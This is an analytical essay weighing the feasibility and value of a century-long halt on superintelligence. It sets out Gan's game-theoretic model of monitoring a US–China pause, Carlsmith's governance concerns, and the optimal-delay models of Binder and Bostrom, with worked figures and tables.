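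Restraint has lasted best where breaches were easy to see or people could get most of what they wanted another way. Atmospheric nuclear tests spread fallout that other countries can detect, and underground tests were an adequate substitute. Gan mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals too.

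Nuclear non-proliferation is probably the best example of restraint despite a high reward. The main treaty has been in force since 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people once feared. But North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb. Making bomb material still takes large, expensive plants, while AI of a given ability gets much cheaper every year. No precedent involves a century of compliance despite both a high reward and a rapidly falling cost.

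This is weak evidence that such a halt is impossible, since governments have hardly ever tried one. Carlsmith borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares to show what countries can do when they are frightened enough. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But that effort lasted six years, and a century-long halt would have to continue for decades after the fear had faded.

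### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

Even if both governments stay willing, an agreement can become too expensive to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a three-year pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI but carry on with safety research. Either can cheat by secretly continuing to improve its AI.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at random, at an average rate of m discoveries a month. If a cheating country needs w months to overtake the other, the chance of getting that far undiscovered is e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets 1, because the other side restarts its own programme and the race is back on. Cheating gains 2.2 over a race when it succeeds, and keeping the agreement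 gains 1.5 for certain, so cheating doesn't pay if

2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5.

This means m must be at least 0.383/w. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

The rival would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but this time shrinks as both countries add computing power and falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, even if nobody has cheated and the leader has kept its full lead.

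| Change to the assumptions | Last month at which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The rival also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much computing as the leader | Never works |

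Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer to keep, and so worth more to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until too little of the three years remains for a side that cheats to overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule.

Gan chose these inputs rather than estimating them. Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and on controlling the technology, and the other payoffs are also illustrative. The base case assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries cooperate and 40% if both race. The result changes a great deal when Gan uses the risks from the accompanying takeoff model, about 2% and 80%. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat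 believable, but the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the same model, a leader that paused for all three years while its rival cheated would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If governments cared only about who got there first, the rival would gain little from this kind of cheating, and the agreement could last longer.

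The benefit of the pause also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's takeoff continues instead, the risk after the same pause is 79%. The exact months therefore deserve little confidence. The mechanism is more convincing, because it requires only growing computing power and a limit on what countries will pay for monitoring.

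Limiting the growth of computing power would let the agreement last longer. Gan doesn't model a freeze on chips, but the equations give a rough estimate of its effect. If the rival's computing stopped growing on the day the pause began, the rival would need about 15 months to overtake the leader, however late it started. That is well above 6.9 months, so the agreement would have no end date.

If computing grew very slowly instead, the agreement would fail once the rival had about 14 times as much computing power as at the start. Over a century, that allows one doubling every 26 years. If computation per dollar kept doubling every 2.1 years, even a secret programme with a fixed budget would pass the limit in about eight years. A model of eighteen months of takeoff is weak evidence about a century, but a halt that didn't restrict chip makers would clearly be very hard to sustain for that long.

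Plan A would let chip production continue, in the hope that AI will make everyone much richer during the delay. New chips would go only to data centres that both countries can inspect. If the deal broke down, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed, so that a new race would start with roughly the computing power that existed when the deal began. Each country would therefore have to keep its most valuable industry where its rival could destroy it.

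### What restraint would cost

Gan assumes that a side benefits from cheating if it isn't detected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the usual comparison, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country wins a race to superintelligence, 60% if its rival wins and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, you have good reason to race too. If it holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and cooperation in it depends more on trust than on punishment.

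Gan puts the risk of catastrophe after successful cheating at 20%, but if it were above 34%, the game would become a stag hunt. At 34%, cheating would have a payoff of 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement, and at any higher risk its payoff would be lower, even if nobody was watching. How much monitoring an agreement needs therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes its own AI to be. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may race regardless of what others do, and may not want an agreement at all.

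Carlsmith's main argument for being able to restrain AI is that safety research takes time, and in some realistic cases humanity survives only if developers slow down enough to do it. Ruling out a slowdown would then mean accepting that humanity will die in those cases. He therefore wants governments to "build the brakes" now, so they can use them if the evidence gets worse. He doesn't think the benefits of a halt always outweigh the harms, and he disagrees with people who would give up technical safety research to campaign for a ban.

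He worries most about who would have the power to slow or stop development. Within one country, a regulator could approve AI models while companies went on competing, much as the American aviation regulator certifies airliners without building any. But the United States and China have no neutral regulator above them. To judge whether the next American model was safe, international inspectors might need to see its developer's most valuable secrets, and the US government would expect those secrets to reach Beijing.

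The two countries could avoid this by sharing everything, but then the leader would give up its lead. They could instead merge their work into one international project, or one of them could become strong enough to impose the rules on everybody else. Either way, very few people might end up controlling the world's most powerful technology. Carlsmith finds dominance by one country especially worrying, even if that country is a democracy. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, in a company or a government that got far enough ahead.

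He also worries that democracies could slow down and let authoritarian countries catch up, perhaps to the point of permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A halt that stopped every country's progress would preserve the democracies' lead, but in practice a pause gives the country behind more time to catch up. Threatening to attack the data centres of any country that broke the rules might deter violations, but it could also start a war between great powers.

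Carlsmith also thinks it would take frightening levels of surveillance to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden AI research. One commenter on *AI 2040* wanted legal penalties for sharing new machine learning discoveries. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. A government that restricted the research for a century would also have to convince several generations of the danger while keeping much of the evidence from them.

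For these reasons Carlsmith expects limits on computing to work for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but doubts that a halt could last for decades. Using an older estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, he calculates that a group with a tenth of the leader's computing could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, these times fall to about 15 months and two and a half years.

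A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress considerably. If progress were ten times slower than the sixfold rate, the group with a hundredth of the computing would catch up in about 26 years. To keep that group behind for a century, the world would have to hold algorithmic improvement below about 4.7% a year.

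## When waiting lowers total risk: decision models

Even a halt that held for a century would lower total risk only if the risk from the step to superintelligence fell faster than other dangers grew. Several researchers have built simple models of this trade-off to find the best time to launch superintelligence. In most of these models, some waiting is best, but usually for years or decades rather than a century.

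### Binder's rule

Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, tracks only whether humanity survives. It assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence ends all other extinction risks and that a failed launch causes human extinction.

Let h be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity, and let r be the risk that a launch causes a catastrophe. Humanity's chance of coming through is

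(chance of surviving until launch) × (1 − r).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the fraction h. If safety work lowers r, the second factor grows by the yearly fall in r divided by 1 − r. Waiting therefore pays as long as

(yearly fall in r) / (1 − r) > h.

People should wait as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than other dangers reduce it. Suppose the risk of a failed launch is 20% and another year of work would cut it to 19%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%. If other dangers reduce that chance by only 0.1% a year, the extra year is well worth waiting.

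Suppose instead that safety work removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk every year. The yearly fall is then k × r, and the best time to launch is when r has dropped to

h / (h + k).

With a background danger of 0.1% a year and safety progress that cuts AI risk by 10% a year, waiting lowers total risk until AI risk falls to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 29 years.

A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would be willing to launch an AI system once the system's risk fell to about 9%, long before humanity as a whole should. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the total danger. If the technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government might launch at once, when it would otherwise have waited.

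### What a century's wait has to achieve

The earlier example of state and step hazard had a 20% AI risk today and a background danger of 0.1% a year, which adds up to about 9.5% over a century. Waiting the century is better than launching now only if

0.905 × (1 − r) > 0.80,

that is, if the later risk is below about 11.6%. Safety work would have to remove only a little more than 0.5% of the remaining risk each year to get there.

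But waiting a century can be safer than launching today and still be far too long. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, the total chance of catastrophe is 20% for a launch today, about 4% for a launch in 29 years and about 9.5% for a launch in a hundred years. Almost all of the risk in the hundred-year case comes from the wait itself.

The answer also depends heavily on the background danger:

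| Background danger per year | Total over a century | Later AI risk must be below, if it is 20% now | Later AI risk must be below, if it is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 49.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 44.7% |
| 0.2% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 38.9% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | Impossible | 17.5% |
| 1% | 63.4% | Impossible | Impossible |

If launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk, a century's delay is not justified when the background danger exceeds about 0.22% a year, even if the delay would make superintelligence perfectly safe.

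The best-known estimates of background danger come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses them to weigh the same trade-off. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war and from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. With other environmental damage, these total roughly 0.3% a century, as in the first row of the table. Ord was much more worried about future technologies, and put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. With his other future dangers, the total apart from AI is about 9%, close to the second row.

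These are one philosopher's judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. Ord also made them before AI models could help anyone plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. If the yearly rate implied by his 9% is ten times too low, the last row applies and waiting a century makes no sense, while if it is ten times too high, the background danger hardly matters.

A constant yearly rate also misdescribes some dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats risks from synthetic biology and nanotechnology mainly as step risks, like the risk from superintelligence. After a long delay, people would have had to take those steps first, without a superintelligence to help. Whether that is worse depends on the order in which the technologies arrive, which a single number for h leaves out.

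### The interests of people now alive

Binder's rule gives no weight to people who die of old age during the wait. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead counts only the interests of people who already exist, a standpoint philosophers call *person-affecting*.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now then lengthens the average life if

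(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. The threshold depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safer AI, he gets nearly the same rule as Binder, but with a much larger background risk. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years means a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the 0.1% extinction risk used above. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait falls from 29 years to about eight months.

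Most of the waits in Bostrom's basic table are similarly short. At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is about nine years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and about four years if it removes half. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and achieves too little when it is very slow. The longest is 58 years, for an initial risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year.

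On this view, a century is far too long to wait. At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, only about 8% of the people alive today would still be alive after a century, and the true share would be smaller because death rates rise with age. Even if the launch were then perfectly safe, people now alive would get an average of about 152 more years, compared with 1,120 if the launch happened today at a 20% risk. Waiting the century would be better only if the risk today were above about 89%.

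The best wait can exceed a century when Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes only 0.1% of it each year, the best wait is 142 years. At an initial risk of 80%, it is 612 years. But only about 3% of people now alive would survive for 142 years in this model, and practically nobody would survive for 612. In both cases, the model implies that people alive today would do better to live out their lives without superintelligence.

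People would lose less by waiting if they lived longer. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence, since most people could still expect to be alive then. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although it would change his results more than most of the refinements he models.

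### Counting future generations

On an *impersonal* view, which also counts everyone who might live later, the deaths during a delay are a small part of the total. Bostrom took this view himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last another billion years, a century's delay would take up one ten-millionth of that future, so it would be worth accepting for any reduction in extinction risk above 0.00001 percentage points. The length of the delay then hardly matters in itself, which leaves Binder's question of how to make survival most likely.

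Several critics objected that the 2026 paper left this view out. The mathematician Olle Häggström (*Full speed ahead!*) was dismayed that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish concern for far-future people, had postponed that analysis to a later paper. He also thinks few of the people the calculation is meant to benefit would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

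In a comment on Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit made the related point that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of their own remaining years leaves out both wishes. The surgery comparison involves a patient deciding whether to have an operation, while the model has a planner deciding for everyone. Another commenter, habryka, observed that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago as a result.

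Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can stand for the expected share of people killed. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years would then pass his simplest test, because it would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would accept that trade, which suggests that average lifespan is a poor measure of what present people want.

Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one element of a more plausible mixed view, and thinks it worth working out what each element implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That describes most public spending fairly well, but it doesn't follow that voters are indifferent to extinction.

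The dispute matters a great deal for a delay of ten or thirty years. It matters less for a century, because even a planner who cares only about long-run survival should stop waiting after 29 years if the initial risk is 20%, the background danger is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

### Whether faster growth is safer

The models so far hold the background danger constant, but technology changes it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens.

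In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each level and less total risk. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe, which takes a century at the present rate of progress. The total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the risk is about 9.5%. If progress stops permanently during this stage, the yearly risk continues indefinitely and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

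Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so growth can bring forward serious precautions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner for the same idea. Growth may raise the yearly danger and still be worth it, because it leaves fewer dangerous years before people can afford to be safe.

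This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against a century-long halt to AI development. The result concerns technological progress as a whole, while a moratorium on AI would let researchers keep improving vaccines and nuclear safeguards. The halt would also be temporary. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would add the 9.5% already counted, but the safety work done in that time might reduce risk by more than that.

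The argument also changes when the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones. As in Gan's model of a pause, going faster then makes no direct difference to total risk if the hazard is proportional to speed, and can increase it if the hazard rises more steeply. In the steeper case there can be a safest rate of growth, which is above zero as long as any state risk exists, according to a passage from a recent version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in December 2025 that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

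One of their examples comes closer to the case for delay. Suppose precautions improve with time, however fast technology advances, so that the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the hazards over all future time add up to 2, and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows with the power 1.5 instead, precautions don't improve fast enough to offset it, so the hazards add up to infinity and the chance is zero. The case for slowing AI is therefore stronger the more safety comes from the passage of time rather than from technological progress itself.

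The case for hurrying AI depends more on longer lives than on higher incomes, which alone may justify very little risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a planner who weighs faster growth from AI against a chance of extinction that rises with consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, the planner tolerates hardly any extinction risk, however fast the growth. Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which the acceptable risk also depends heavily on this assumption, but is much higher if AI lowers death rates.

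### When a century would be the best wait

Applying Binder's rule to a range of inputs gives the best wait for a planner who cares only about long-run survival:

| Background danger per year | AI risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 300 years | 90 years | 51 years |
| 0.01% | 80% | 437 years | 117 years | 64 years |
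| 0.1% | 20% | 79 years | 46 years | 29 years |
| 0.1% | 80% | 217 years | 73 years | 42 years |
| 1% | 20% | Launch now | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 80% | 47 years | 31 years | 21 years |

Waiting a century or more is best in four of the eighteen cases. All four have a background danger of 0.1% or less and safety progress of 5% a year or less, and three also have an 80% initial risk. With a 20% initial risk and a background danger of 0.1%, no constant rate of safety progress makes waiting a century the best choice. The longest optimal wait in that case is about 80 years, when safety work removes a little over 1% of the risk each year.

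People who think superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone, and that making it safe is very hard, can therefore reasonably favour a century-long halt. They would also need to think the world is otherwise quite safe and care a great deal about future people. Someone who accepts the high initial risk but expects safety research to go well should want a shorter one.

How long it makes sense to wait also depends on how safety research lowers risk over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offered a guess in 2022 that superintelligence built then would carry a 50% risk, and that each year of research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that steady pace, the risk would reach zero after fifty years, and there would be no reason to wait longer. At half a point a year, reaching zero would take a century.

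### Safety research without advanced systems

All these models assume that safety research continues throughout the wait, but during a halt researchers could not study the systems they were trying to make safe. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before such systems exist, because nobody can test a method on a design that is still unknown. Once the systems exist, researchers can examine them and use their abilities to speed up safety research. He therefore recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing before full deployment.

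In one of Bostrom's scenarios, capable systems are available immediately. Safety work then lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The table compares the best pauses he found for people alive today with those Binder's rule gives for the same scenario, at a background danger of 0.1%.

| Risk when capable systems first exist | Best pause for people now alive | Best pause for long-run survival |
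|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 6 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 78 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 102 years |

The long pauses in the last column come from the slow final phase, when a planner with no concern for present lives keeps waiting for gains of 2% a year. They also depend on the world staying safe while people keep a potential superintelligence switched off. Bostrom thinks nearly capable systems would more likely raise the danger, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. If the background danger were 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the 102-year pause would shrink to about 30 years.

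Bostrom chose these rates of safety progress as illustrations, and published assumptions vary widely. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing into safety could halve the hazard every 2.9 months, a reduction of about 94% a year. With a 20% initial risk and a background danger of 0.1%, the best wait would be about two years at that rate, compared with 79 years if the hazard fell by 1% a year.

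As Ord and Stein-Perlman argued, research close to the goal is probably more useful, because researchers can better see what they face. Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. A halt now would leave researchers with those models, so they would be much better off than under a halt in 2015. They could spend decades studying how the models work inside, developing theory and testing ways to supervise them.

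But they could stop learning from that work. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50%, falls each year by 5% of its current level for twenty years and then stops falling, because the remaining problems appear only in stronger systems. With a background danger of 0.1% a year, launching after twenty years gives humanity about an 80% chance of surviving. Waiting another eighty years lowers that chance to about 74%. It would be better to let developers build a slightly stronger system under tight controls, study it and then decide whether to stop again.

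Bostrom also models a decision that depends on test results. Nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut it by another 20%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so the tests catch very dangerous systems much more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. In the scenario above, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The gain is modest because the tests are crude. Better tests would make a flexible rule more valuable, but researchers couldn't test the system if a halt forbade anyone to build it.
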